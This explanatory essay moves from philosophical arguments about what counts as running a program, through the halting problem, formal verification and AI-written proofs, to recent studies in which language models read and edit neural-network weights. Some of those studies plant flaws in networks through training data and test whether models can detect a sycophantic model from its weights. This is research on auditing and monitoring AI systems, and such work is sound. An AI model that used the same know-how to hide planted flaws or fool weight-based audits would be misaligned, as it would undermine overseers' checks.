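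Take a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Light and other outside influences keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call its range of states in the first minute $s_1$, in the second $s_2$, and so on, and label them like this:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
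| Rock's physical state | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ | $s_5$ | $s_6$ | $s_7$ |
| Label | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

If A means "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B means "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$", the rock has gone through the machine's states in the right order. The same method works for any other sequence. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argued similarly that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it had the same structure as the program.

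Chalmers replies that the labels describe only what happened on one occasion. To run a program, an object must also be such that it would have done the right thing if circumstances had been different. This is clearer for a machine with an input, such as a lamp with a push button:

| Lamp now | Button not pressed | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|
| off | stays off | comes on |
| on | stays on | goes off |

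Suppose the lamp is off at first, and someone presses the button in the first and third minutes only. The lamp is then off, on, on and off in the first four minutes. We can label $s_1$ to $s_4$ the same way and count a tap on the rock as a press. If someone taps the rock in the first and third minutes, it matches the lamp in all four minutes.

But if nobody had pressed the button in the first minute, the lamp would have stayed off. If nobody had tapped the rock, it would still have been in almost the same state in the second minute, and that state is either labelled "on" or has no label. The lamp follows all four entries in its table, but the labels on the rock fit only the sequence they came from.

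### Repairing the reply

This reply isn't quite enough, as Chalmers admits. A simple machine could print 0 whatever number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If we give the simple machine a full record of its inputs and a dial with enough settings, every possible history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state. We can then label each of those states with the one the prime tester would have reached. The labels fit every history, including those that never happened, yet the simple machine never tests whether a number is prime.

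Chalmers therefore also requires that separate parts of the object hold the program's variables and affect one another as the program specifies. A program with three variables needs three such parts. To fake this with records, each part would have to store the complete previous state of all three, so the object would triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as large. Like Block's table of conversations, such an object is possible in principle but not in the actual universe. Chalmers thinks that even a hypothetical object of this kind should not count as running the program, but he leaves finding a definition that excludes it as an open problem.

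Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed another condition in 2024, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains with a rock warming in the sun. A physical state must carry exactly as much information about the rest of the computation as its label does. Knowing that the lamp is on, for example, doesn't reveal how often it has been on before. The rock fails the condition because anyone who knows it is in $s_3$ also knows that this is the second A in the sequence, which the label alone doesn't reveal. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, judges their account a success overall, though he finds its treatment of consciousness hasty.

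Putnam's argument still has some force when applied to consciousness. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends only the weaker claim that, for a limited time, any open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program. If a mind depended only on what actually happens in a machine, this claim would be enough to challenge the view that running a program can produce consciousness. It doesn't affect what a device is capable of, because capabilities include responses to untried inputs.

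Searle conceded that a stricter definition could probably exclude his wall. His deeper objection was that 0s and 1s, unlike mass, are not physical features of anything, and that somebody has to assign them. A single logic gate shows what he meant. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
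| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The third column is the operation AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. The fourth is OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses a similar example, in which the answer depends on what uses the output. Chalmers accepts that an object can run more than one program, but he insists that whether a particular description fits is an objective matter. Both descriptions fit the gate, and no labelling of this kind would turn it into an adder. If its output drives a lamp that lights at high voltage, the lamp comes on only when both inputs are high, whichever voltage we call 1.

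## What can reading the program settle?

Space Invaders and Pitfall run on the same console, with the same transistors, so anyone who wants to know what the console does has to read the program on the cartridge. Reading can also be safer than running. The command `rm -rf ~` deletes all of the user's files on many computers, and *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza et al., 2025) recommends looking it up in the manual instead of trying it.

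A reader has to know exactly what a programming language's symbols mean. Bernardi and colleagues give two nearly identical programs, one in OCaml and one in Haskell, that multiply the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. For $n = 30$, the Haskell program gives the correct answer, which has 33 digits. The OCaml program gives 458793068007522304, because OCaml's ordinary whole numbers have only 63 bits and the language drops any extra bits without a warning.

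There is no routine method for working out what every program will do, even if the reader knows the language perfectly and has the whole program.

### The halting problem

One of the simplest questions about a program is whether it will ever stop. A routine method for answering it could itself be written as a program, H. Given the text of any program p and any input x, H would always finish, and would print "stops" if p eventually stops on x and "runs forever" if it doesn't. The proof that H can't exist is short:

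1. Suppose somebody has written H.
2. A program's text is a string of characters, so a program can receive a program's text as its input, even its own. A program that counts words can count the words in itself.
3. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D runs H to find out whether p would stop if it received its own text. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.
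4. Give D its own text. If H prints "stops", D loops forever, so H was wrong. If H prints "runs forever", D stops, so H was wrong again.

The argument goes back to Turing's 1936 paper on universal machines. It holds no matter how H works, so a faster computer or a cleverer programmer wouldn't help.

### Rice's theorem

People usually want to know more than whether a program stops, such as whether it sorts a list correctly or ever prints a password. In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed that no method can decide such questions for every program either. His theorem covers every property that depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or none do.

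The theorem follows from the halting problem. Take the property of doubling, which a program has if it prints $2n$ for every whole number $n$ it receives. Suppose a program R could decide whether any given program doubles. To find out whether some program p stops on input x, write this new program, T:

1. Receive a number $n$.
2. Run p on x, without showing the result.
3. Print $2n$.

If p stops on x, T always reaches its last line, so it doubles. If p runs forever, T never prints anything, so it doesn't. Applying R to T would therefore show whether p stops on x. Since no method can do that for every p and x, R can't exist.

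The same argument works for another property if we replace the last line of T with a program that has the property, and if a program that runs forever without printing anything lacks it. If such a program has the property, as with "never prints a password", we can apply the argument to the opposite property, since a method that decides one decides the other.

Brown, Mulder and Mulder (2024), in *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion*, write that the theorem makes any non-trivial property of a program undecidable. This is slightly too strong, because anyone can count a program's bytes, or run it for 1,000 steps to see whether it stops by then. A program's text can also rule out some behaviour. A program that has no instruction to operate the loudspeaker, and can't change its own instructions, will never make a sound through the loudspeaker.

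### A method for all programs and a proof about one

The theorems rule out any single method that gives the right answer for every program, but somebody may still be able to prove something about a particular program. Take a program that receives a whole number, subtracts 1 until it reaches 0, and stops. Anyone can see that it stops for every starting number, though there are too many starting numbers to test. The halting problem therefore doesn't support the conclusion in *Causality, Information and Biological Computation* (Zenil, Schmidt and Tegnér, 2015) that one must proceed "by testing and only by testing". Testing is at a disadvantage with programs that run forever, which is why the volunteers who settled the fifth busy beaver number needed proofs.

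The halting problem is decidable for any single program on a given input. The program either stops or doesn't, so one of two short programs, "print yes" and "print no", gives the right answer, though we may not know which.

Even a patient reader can't always find a proof that a program runs forever. Suppose some list of true axioms were enough to prove this for every program that runs forever. We could then settle any case by running the program on one computer while another worked through all possible proofs, until either the program stopped or a proof that it never stops turned up. That would be a way to build H, which is impossible, so some programs must run forever although the axioms can't prove it. Adding more axioms would help with some of these programs but, by the same argument, would always leave others.

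### A bell that may never ring

This program is short enough to read in a minute:

```
n = 4
repeat:
    found = no
    for each a from 2 to n - 2:
        if a is prime and n - a is prime: found = yes
    if found = no: ring the bell and stop
    n = n + 2
```

The program starts with 4, which is 2 + 2, and goes on to 6 (3 + 3), 8 (3 + 5) and 10 (3 + 7). It rings the bell if it reaches an even number that is not the sum of two primes. The conjecture that no such number exists goes back to a letter Christian Goldbach wrote to Leonhard Euler in 1742. As with the program that searches for exceptions to Fermat's Last Theorem, a reader can understand every line without knowing whether the program will stop, because knowing that the bell will never ring means knowing that Goldbach's conjecture is true.

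The conjecture is still open in early December 2026. Computers have checked every even number up to $4 \times 10^{18}$, according to *The exceptional set of the Goldbach problem* (Bhowmik and Grimmelt, 2026), which in July called a full proof "clearly out of reach". In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). In that version, each of the two numbers needs only an odd number of prime factors instead of having to be prime, so 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2, is allowed.

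In November, Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh (2026) presented what they describe as a full proof in *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture*. According to their summary, the proof works by showing that the number of ways to write $2n$ as a sum of two primes is of the order $\mathcal{O}(n/\ln^2 n)$. In standard notation this is an upper limit, which doesn't show that there is even one way. They may mean something stronger, but mathematicians have not accepted the conjecture as proved.

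The bell's silence up to $4 \times 10^{18}$ is good evidence that it will never ring, but patterns in the primes can last a very long time and then fail. One standard formula overestimates how many primes there are below every number checked up to $10^{19}$, yet mathematicians have proved that it gives an underestimate somewhere near $1.4 \times 10^{316}$, as plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* explains. Checking the search more carefully doesn't remove this difficulty. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) describes a search for exceptions to a different conjecture, in which a proof checker certified every step. This makes the search much more trustworthy, but it still can't show whether there are exceptions above $10^{14}$.

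### Real devices are finite

Both theorems are about programs that can use any amount of memory, so strictly speaking they don't apply to real devices. Since a device with $n$ bits of memory and no input must stop or repeat itself within $2^n$ steps, running it for that long would settle the question.

A device with an input takes more work to check. For the handheld game, a checker could start from the state at switch-on and work out the next state for each of the nine joystick positions. It would then repeat this for each new state, keeping a list of those already visited. Once no new states turned up, the list would cover everything the handheld can ever do. But the list could have up to $2^{1024}$ entries. A computer that checks a billion states a second gets through about $2^{55}$ in a year, which is enough for a device with 55 bits of memory, or just under seven bytes. In the same time,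 a million such computers could check a device with only 20 more bits.

If the handheld ran the Goldbach program, it would run out of memory before $n$ reached $2^{1024}$. Whether the bell rings before then depends on a finite set of numbers, but there are too many for anyone to check. Searches so far have reached numbers of about 62 bits, and each further bit doubles how many there are to check.

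A method that is right about every program must sometimes take about as long as running the program would. The argument about D shows this too, if we add a deadline. Suppose H could work out, for every program, whether it stops within a trillion steps, and never needed more than half a trillion steps to do so. We build D as before, so that it loops forever if H prints "stops in time" and otherwise stops at once. Given its own text, D would stop in time exactly when H printed that it wouldn't, so no such H can exist.

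### Reasoning about many states at once

A reader can rule out some behavior without going through the program's states one at a time. Suppose only two instructions in the handheld's program change the position of the bat. One subtracts 1 if the player pushes left and the position is above 0. The other adds 1 if the player pushes right and the position is below 150. Because the bat starts at 75 and neither instruction can take it below 0 or above 150, it stays in that range in every state the handheld can reach, whatever the sequence of pushes.

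The proof depends on the word "only". An error elsewhere in the program might overwrite the byte that holds the bat's position, much as the memory error in Pokémon Yellow lets players change memory they shouldn't be able to change. A complete proof has to rule out such an overwrite for every instruction that writes to memory.

A static analyser is software that searches for such arguments without running the program. A common technique is to keep a range of possible values for each variable. If the ball's column is between 0 and 159, and the program divides it by 8 and rounds down to find which of 20 bricks is above the ball, the result is between 0 and 19. The program therefore never looks for a brick beyond the end of the row.

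Ranges lose information, however. Suppose the program copies the column and subtracts the copy from the original. The answer is always 0, but an analyser that keeps only ranges will calculate that it lies between −159 and 159. If the program then uses the answer as a brick number, the analyser will give a false alarm.

By Rice's theorem, an analyser for such properties that finishes on every program must sometimes give a wrong or inconclusive answer, but its designers can choose which way it errs. An aircraft manufacturer might want the kind just described, which never passes an unsafe program but raises alarms about some safe ones. Other tools report only errors for which they can produce an actual input, so their users waste less time on false alarms but have no guarantee that a program is safe when the tool finds nothing.

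### Languages in which every program stops

Another approach is to restrict what programmers can write. Karper (2013), in *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability*, describes a small language called FOR, in which every program stops. Its only kind of loop goes through a list one item at a time, and the list's length can't change once the loop has begun. FOR programs can still add, multiply, raise to powers and test whether a number is prime.

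Because every FOR program is guaranteed to stop, no FOR program can run every FOR program from its text, as a universal machine would. If one could, it would be easy to write a FOR program that runs a given program on that program's own text, then outputs "true" if the result is "false" and "false" otherwise. Given its own text, this program would have to output "true" if it outputs "false", and "false" if it outputs "true". A program that ran forever would avoid the contradiction by giving no output, but FOR has no such programs. Karper then adds a second kind of loop, which repeats while a condition holds. A program in the extended language can run any program written in that language, but some of these programs never stop.

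Even when we know that a program always stops, other questions about it can remain open. A FOR program can test whether a given even number is the sum of two primes, and it will always finish. But no one has proved that it outputs "true" for every even number above 2, a claim known as Goldbach's conjecture.

Most widely used languages have a "for" loop, but it often isn't guaranteed to end. Karper points out that in C, for example, a loop meant to count from 0 to 9 will never end if the instructions inside it keep subtracting 1 from the counter.

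### A proved operating system kernel

For important software, people sometimes write a full proof and have a computer check every step. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system's kernel, the core part that controls what other programs can do with the machine. It has 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024). That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The kernel's developers reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about 20 person-years, including building the tools for it. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two.

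The proof established that the kernel's code does what a detailed specification requires, which implies, among other things, that the kernel never gets stuck in an endless loop. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because the developers needed a proof about only one program, which they had designed to make the proof manageable.

The 2009 proof also assumed that the hardware worked as described and that the compiler, which translates the code into the processor's own instructions, made no mistakes. The team later extended the proof to the translated code for some processors. Another solution is to prove the compiler correct, as CompCert's developers did. Bernardi and colleagues report that Airbus used CompCert to cut the longest running time of some of its software by 12%.

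In 2013 Murray and colleagues proved that seL4 keeps one program's secrets from another. Böhme recounts that four years later the Spectre attack got round this guarantee by exploiting something the proof had omitted. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting on them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work may have left data in a fast temporary memory. An attacker can time reads of various items to find out which ones are in that memory, and so work out the secret.

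Every step of the seL4 proof was valid, but the proof was about a model of the processor that left out timing. Similarly, some cells in Thompson's evolved circuit had an effect through a route missing from the diagram. Böhme argues that to restore the guarantee completely, the seL4 project would have to describe every way a processor's shortcuts can depend on a secret, including shortcuts not yet invented.

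Specifications can also leave things out. In 2023, researchers found that the cropping tool on Google's Android phones left the cropped-out parts of pictures in the file. Someone who cropped the number out of a picture of a credit card before sharing it might have shared the number too. A proof that the tool displayed the cropped picture correctly would not have revealed this unless the specification also required the tool to delete the rest. Brown and colleagues note that most programs have no detailed specification, so it may be unclear what counts as correct behaviour.

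The program installed in a device may also differ from the source code that somebody read. And programmers can make code deliberately unreadable.

Even so, proofs and proof attempts have revealed errors that other methods missed. Researchers using the verification tool KeY found a bug in the standard sorting routines of Python and Java, which programmers worldwide were using. According to Bernardi and colleagues, Amazon engineers reported a bug in the company's DynamoDB database that extensive reviews and testing had missed.

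### AI-written proofs

When the seL4 team did its work, people had to write nearly every line of such a proof. By late 2026 AI was writing far longer ones. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with the company's Claude model. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof has about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and passed the checks of Lean's own organisations by the next day. It has 85 times as many lines as the seL4 proof. In October OpenAI had released proofs of more than 300 results, about 300 of them machine-checked. Each took about three hours of computing time, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026).

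These figures are for mathematics, and they don't show how much work it would take to verify a kernel today. But software proofs use the same kinds of language and checker. They also tend to be long and tedious, with fewer deep ideas than proofs of famous theorems, so the 20 person-years that seL4 took are probably a poor guide to the effort needed now.

AI has done less to reduce the work of deciding what to prove. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but somebody still has to make sure that it is the right statement, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out. This is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have agreed on what it means for more than a century. It is harder for the specification of seL4, which runs to thousands of lines and had no famous conjecture to be compared with.

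## What can be read from a trained network's weights?

The Goldbach program's author helps readers by using names such as "found" and "prime" to show what the parts are for, and by making each line do one thing. A trained network's weights are numbers such as −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191, without names or comments, and the code that uses them is much the same in a chatbot as in a network that recognises handwriting.

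### Why weights are harder to read than code

A weight's position helps show what it does in the first and last layers of a network, where each weight connects to a known input or output. The position of a unit between them doesn't show what the unit does, because swapping two units in the same layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's computation unchanged. A layer of 32 units has 32!, or about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$, equivalent orders, and which one training produces is arbitrary.

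*OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, an article in t3n, explains that most networks also spread each function over many units and use each unit for several functions. Researchers call this sharing of units superposition. Suppose a network represents three topics with only two numbers. French text raises the first number by 1, football raises the second by 1, and cooking lowers both by 0.7. Later layers can usually tell which topic is present, as long as few texts involve more than one. But French and cooking both change the first number, so a weight that multiplies it has no single meaning.

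In November 2025 OpenAI described an experimental language model with far fewer connections than an ordinary model, so that each function stays in a small part of the network. It is easier to understand but much weaker. Leo Gao, one of its developers, said it was at best as capable as GPT-1, a model from 2018.

### Following one answer through a large model

Researchers have made the most progress with large models by studying how the network processes a particular input. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) describes a method called circuit tracing. The researchers train a second network to rewrite the model's internal numbers as a short list of active features, each responding to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. They then calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the answer.

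In one of their examples, the researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The tracing suggested that the model answered in two steps, with features for Dallas activating a feature for Texas, which then led to "Austin". To check, they replaced the Texas features with features for California while the model was running, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had simply memorised Dallas and Austin as a pair, the swap should have made no difference.

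Anthropic acknowledged that even on short prompts the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Newer tools have given people more to read. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) point out that Anthropic's J-Lens, a tool from 2026, produces more text about a model's inner workings than the model writes. They suggest giving this repetitive work to AI agents.

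A more basic limit is that tracing explains one answer at a time. Knowing how a model gets from Dallas to Austin does not show what it would do with a prompt nobody has thought of. To learn that, one would like to read the weights directly, without choosing an input.

### Weights pasted into a prompt

On 2 November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported, in a blog post called *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that GPT-6 Astra could do some of this. They printed the weights of small networks as rows of numbers, pasted them into a prompt, and asked in plain English what each network did. Other researchers repeated the work within days. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, put similar questions to Claude Opus 5.5 about networks he had trained himself, and fixed his grading rules in advance:

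| Question about the network | Astra, MIT study | Claude, Kundu's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Which game does it play? | 4 of 4 | 14 of 20 |
| Which shape does it draw? | 3 of 3 | 9 of 15 |
| Which language did it learn from? | 6 of 6 | 5 of 15 |
| Which attention heads copy earlier text? | exact in all 3 models | found the main one in 15 of 15 |
| Which of two models is sycophantic? | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

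The networks differed between the studies, so the columns can't be used to rank the two models. Claude's 5 of 15 for language also doesn't show that it could identify the language, because it answered "English" every time and a third of the networks had learned from English.

A sycophantic model agrees with whatever the user suggests. Astra couldn't tell which model in a pair was sycophantic from the weights alone, but it succeeded for all three pairs when it could also see which words the models attended to. Claude succeeded without that help, but Kundu had made the task easier. He supplied the vocabulary and the table that links words to internal numbers, and his sycophantic models had learned mainly to repeat a label, such as "B", from the user's message. Claude, which could run calculations on the weights in Python, found that one model in each pair had attention heads that copied such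 labels much more strongly. There were also only three pairs, and both attempts on each pair relied on the same head. The chance of guessing all three correctly is one in eight.

Copying heads are the most impressive entry in the table because they are in the middle of the network. Claude found them by multiplying weight matrices to see what each head attends to and passes on. Interpretability researchers had published this method years earlier, and neither prompt mentioned it. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*) that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because it had been trained on people's earlier experiments of this kind.

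### What training leaves in the first layer

Goworek and her colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the game experiment three times with each of the four networks, and both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were right all 12 times. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models did no better than chance, so they had been using information in the original weights. This result alone doesn't show what that information was.

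Each game network receives a picture of the board as a 10 × 10 grid, in several channels: one for the player, one for moving objects, one for rewards and so on. The prompt says which channel is which. During training, each step changes a first-layer weight $w$ by

$$\Delta w = -\eta \times x \times \delta$$

where $x$ is the value of the input, $\delta$ measures how the error depends on the unit that receives it, and $\eta$ is the step size. If nothing ever appears in some cell of the grid, $x$ is always 0 there, and the weight keeps its small starting value. The large weights in a channel therefore form a map of where that kind of object appeared. In the player's channel, a row along the bottom is the paddle in Breakout, a column is the bat in Pong, and a set of corridors is the maze in Pac-Man. The software engineer Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code turn the weights into a heatmap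 on which a person can see the same thing. Shuffling destroys the map.

The Turing Institute team tested whether Astra could read more than the map by training networks on three games that were not in the MIT study, two of which the team had invented. In Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by doing nothing for a turn. Astra found the nine holes in all three runs and named the game correctly, but it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. An earlier network, with less training, had learned to use only six of the holes. Astra found exactly those six and called the game a treasure hunt. In the second game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described a player moving down past moving hazards to a target on the bottom row, but it never identified the ship as the source of the hazards, and it called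 the game Frogger.

Astra did make one real inference in the third game, where the player moves only along the middle row and "up" and "down" fire shots. In one run of three, it reasoned that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player, because the player never leaves that row and yet both actions have strong weights of their own. It suggested shooting, with 64% confidence. It did not infer this in the other two runs, and in none of the three did it identify that a missed shot comes back round the other side of the screen.

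Someone checking an unknown device would want to know the rules that Astra missed. A list of places where objects appear is some evidence about the device's task, but it doesn't establish what the device will do.

### Familiar answers

Kundu's Atari networks took the 128 bytes of the console's memory, in order, as input, so there was no board to map. Claude still recognised Pong and Freeway in every attempt and Breakout in four of five, but Ms. Pac-Man in none. It used unusually large weights to identify which bytes mattered. For Pong and Breakout, it then recalled what those bytes hold, which enthusiasts have published in lists. Byte 99 in Breakout, for example, is the ball's horizontal position. For Ms. Pac-Man, it also found the important bytes but could not recall a list that fitted them.

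Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, separated the two with a control. He trained a network of about 127,000 weights on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small pictures in ten classes that have a standard order. In that order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the collection with 90% confidence. Ahmed then rearranged the outputs, which does not change how the network processes a picture, so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude correctly grouped these four outputs together but still named them by the standard order, so it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse. All nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong.

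Claude did worse on less famous datasets. It described networks for handwritten Japanese characters as recognising digits, and a network that sorted satellite pictures into six kinds of land with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs. In the satellite network, it correctly noticed that a feature for dark green favoured one output, but concluded that the output meant "frog" when it meant trees. Kundu saw the same tendency when Claude mistook networks that draw circles for networks that draw handwritten digits.

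Ahmed ran most of his conditions only once, and Claude had no calculator. Following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be beyond any reader, so these results don't show that the information is missing from the weights. Claude did some of the arithmetic very well. For example, it correctly worked out from a few running averages stored in one network that training had stopped after about three steps. But correctly naming a famous network is weak evidence of understanding it.

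### Reading back a network that somebody wrote

Astra can also write weights. Given the rules and source code of Breakout, it produced a working network of 20,486 weights in a single reply, without running or training anything. The MIT team's version scored 517. A network of the same shape that the team had trained scored 25, though their training was probably poor. Goworek and colleagues got scores of 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts.

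They then gave the weights of the MIT network to Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra separately and asked each for an equivalent Python program, without letting either run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The two models also agreed on how the network works. Two units in the first layer track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle towards that column. No unit responds to the bricks. This matched the plan Astra had described when it wrote the network, and both models could recover it even without being told what the game was.

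This network is easy to read because it is a program in disguise. Only 815 of its weights differ from zero, and many of those are in the hundreds. A very large weight makes a unit behave like a switch, as one of the networks that Claude wrote for Kundu shows. It drives a car out of a valley by pushing in whichever direction the car is already moving, and it detects that direction with a unit that computes

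$$\tanh(1000v)$$

where $v$ is the car's velocity and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. At a velocity of 0.01 the result is almost exactly 1, and at −0.01 it is almost exactly −1. A reader can replace the unit with the words "is the car moving right?" and lose practically nothing. With a weight of 1 instead of 1,000, the results would be about 0.01 and −0.01, and how much they mattered would depend on everything else that the next layer added to them.

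Trained networks mostly look like that second case. In a Breakout network produced by ordinary training, nearly all the weights are nonzero, half are smaller than 0.08 in size, and none reaches 9. Each unit responds gradually to many inputs at once, and the next layer mixes the units again. A reader can interpret the first layer because its inputs have labels, but can no longer follow the computation after one or two rounds of mixing. The reader also can't recover a plan behind the weights, because no one ever had one.

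Trained networks may still be readable in principle. Researchers recovered the rule in the network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock, although they ran the network as well as reading its weights. Copying heads are another exception. In both cases, the network contains a tidy mechanism and the reader has the mathematics to recognise it.

Networks are most useful for jobs that nobody knows how to write as a program. Astra was asked to write a network that recognises handwritten digits and built in detectors for strokes and loops, but over three attempts its networks were right only 50% of the time. Comparing each picture with the average picture of each digit gets 82%, and training a network of the same shape gets 97%. For Breakout, ordinary code did better than written weights. So the networks that can be read back as programs are mostly for jobs that an ordinary program could have done.

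### An ability that was present but blocked

The best-known result of the MIT study came from editing Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with about 800 million weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. Astra changed 131,072 of the weights, or 0.016%, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Qwen had a habit of repeating the same pieces of reasoning until it ran out of room. According to the Russian news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens before the edit and 33.1% did afterwards. Astra traced the loops to a particular direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the model's internal numbers, that two of its layers kept adding. It removed this pattern from 64 columns of weights in each of the two layers. The usual way to remove a direction $d$ of length 1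 from a column $v$ is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot d)\,d$$

For example, if $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v = (2, 1)$, then $v \cdot d = 2$ and the new column is $(0.8, -0.6)$. This has no component along $d$, since $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$. The part of $v$ at right angles to $d$ is unchanged.

The edit is very unlikely to have taught Qwen any mathematics. The pattern that Astra removed is a single list of 1,024 numbers, the same length as the real columns, and that is too few to store a knowledge of algebra. The same report describes a control on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets into loops. Astra could not significantly improve its mathematics, because its mistakes were ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra with no single cause to remove. Qwen evidently already had the ability to solve many of the problems, a latent capability in the terms of *The Master Key Hypothesis*,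 but something else in the network prevented it from finishing.

Kundu's replication makes the obstacle look even more superficial. Claude raised the same model from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1% without touching the layers that Astra had changed. Its edits acted on the output, where a model turns a score $z$ for each possible next word into a probability:

$$p \propto e^{z/T}$$

$T$ is the temperature. If two words have scores of 4 and 2 and $T$ is 1, the model picks the first 88% of the time. Halving the scores has the same effect as doubling $T$ and lowers the first word's share to 73%. More randomness makes it easier for the model to leave a loop. Claude's edits shrank all the scores and also changed the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Shrinking the scores alone raised the result to about 21%, which accounts for roughly a third of the improvement.

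Users of an open model can usually set the temperature themselves, so they could have gotten that third without editing any weights. This applies directly only to Claude's edits, but Goworek and colleagues cite a critic who found that the gain from Astra's edit also shrinks sharply under other settings.

The 7.9% figure was a badly misleading measure of what Qwen could do, and reading the raw weights would not have shown this. Astra found the loops by running Qwen on practice problems and analysing it in Python, and then needed the weights to remove the cause. Such repairs are not yet routine. *WeightBench* (2026), which tests language models on reading, fixing and writing weights, concludes that they can write small control networks from scratch but lack the precision to patch existing networks safely.

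### Clinical networks and a calculator

Hospitals may receive a prediction model without the data behind it, which gives them a practical reason to want it audited from its weights. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained small networks to screen requests for radiotherapy plans. A request should go to a physicist if it breaks any of four rules, for instance by setting a lower dose limit for the spinal cord than the patient's anatomy allows. The researchers planted flaws in the networks through the training data and gave Claude Opus 5.5 the rules and the weights, but no tools.

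Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of three weights. These flaws were visible in single units. In three networks the cord rule came into force 3 gray too late (the gray is the unit of dose). A unit that checks this rule adds up

$$w \times \frac{\text{shortfall}}{10} + b$$

where the shortfall is how far the limit is below the achievable dose, and it switches on when the total passes zero. With $w = 1$ and $b = -0.27$, that happens at a shortfall of 2.7 gray instead of at about 0. Claude found the error by making this calculation.

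It did worse on healthy networks, clearing only two of five without being forced to answer and reporting a nonexistent fault in one of the others. This is a problem for an inspector, whose main job is to say when a device is safe to use. Running each network on about 400,000 test requests and comparing its answers with the rules separated the flawed networks from the healthy ones in less than a second.

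Liu and Yang (2026) asked how much the weights contribute in *Computation, not weight access*. Their networks predicted deaths among simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage, and most contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that starts to rise once a laboratory value passes 6. Without tools, Astra found the relationship in all 12 attempts on networks of 353 weights. On networks of 3,457 weights, it still found the threshold but found a relationship between two laboratory values in only one of three attempts. With a calculator, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights.

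In some of those attempts, the calculator let Astra query the network's predictions but hid the weights. Astra did no measurably worse than when it could also see the weights. These networks were smooth functions of at most 20 inputs, which suited them to querying. Querying would be less reliable for finding a fault that appears only for one rare input.

### Signs of tampering

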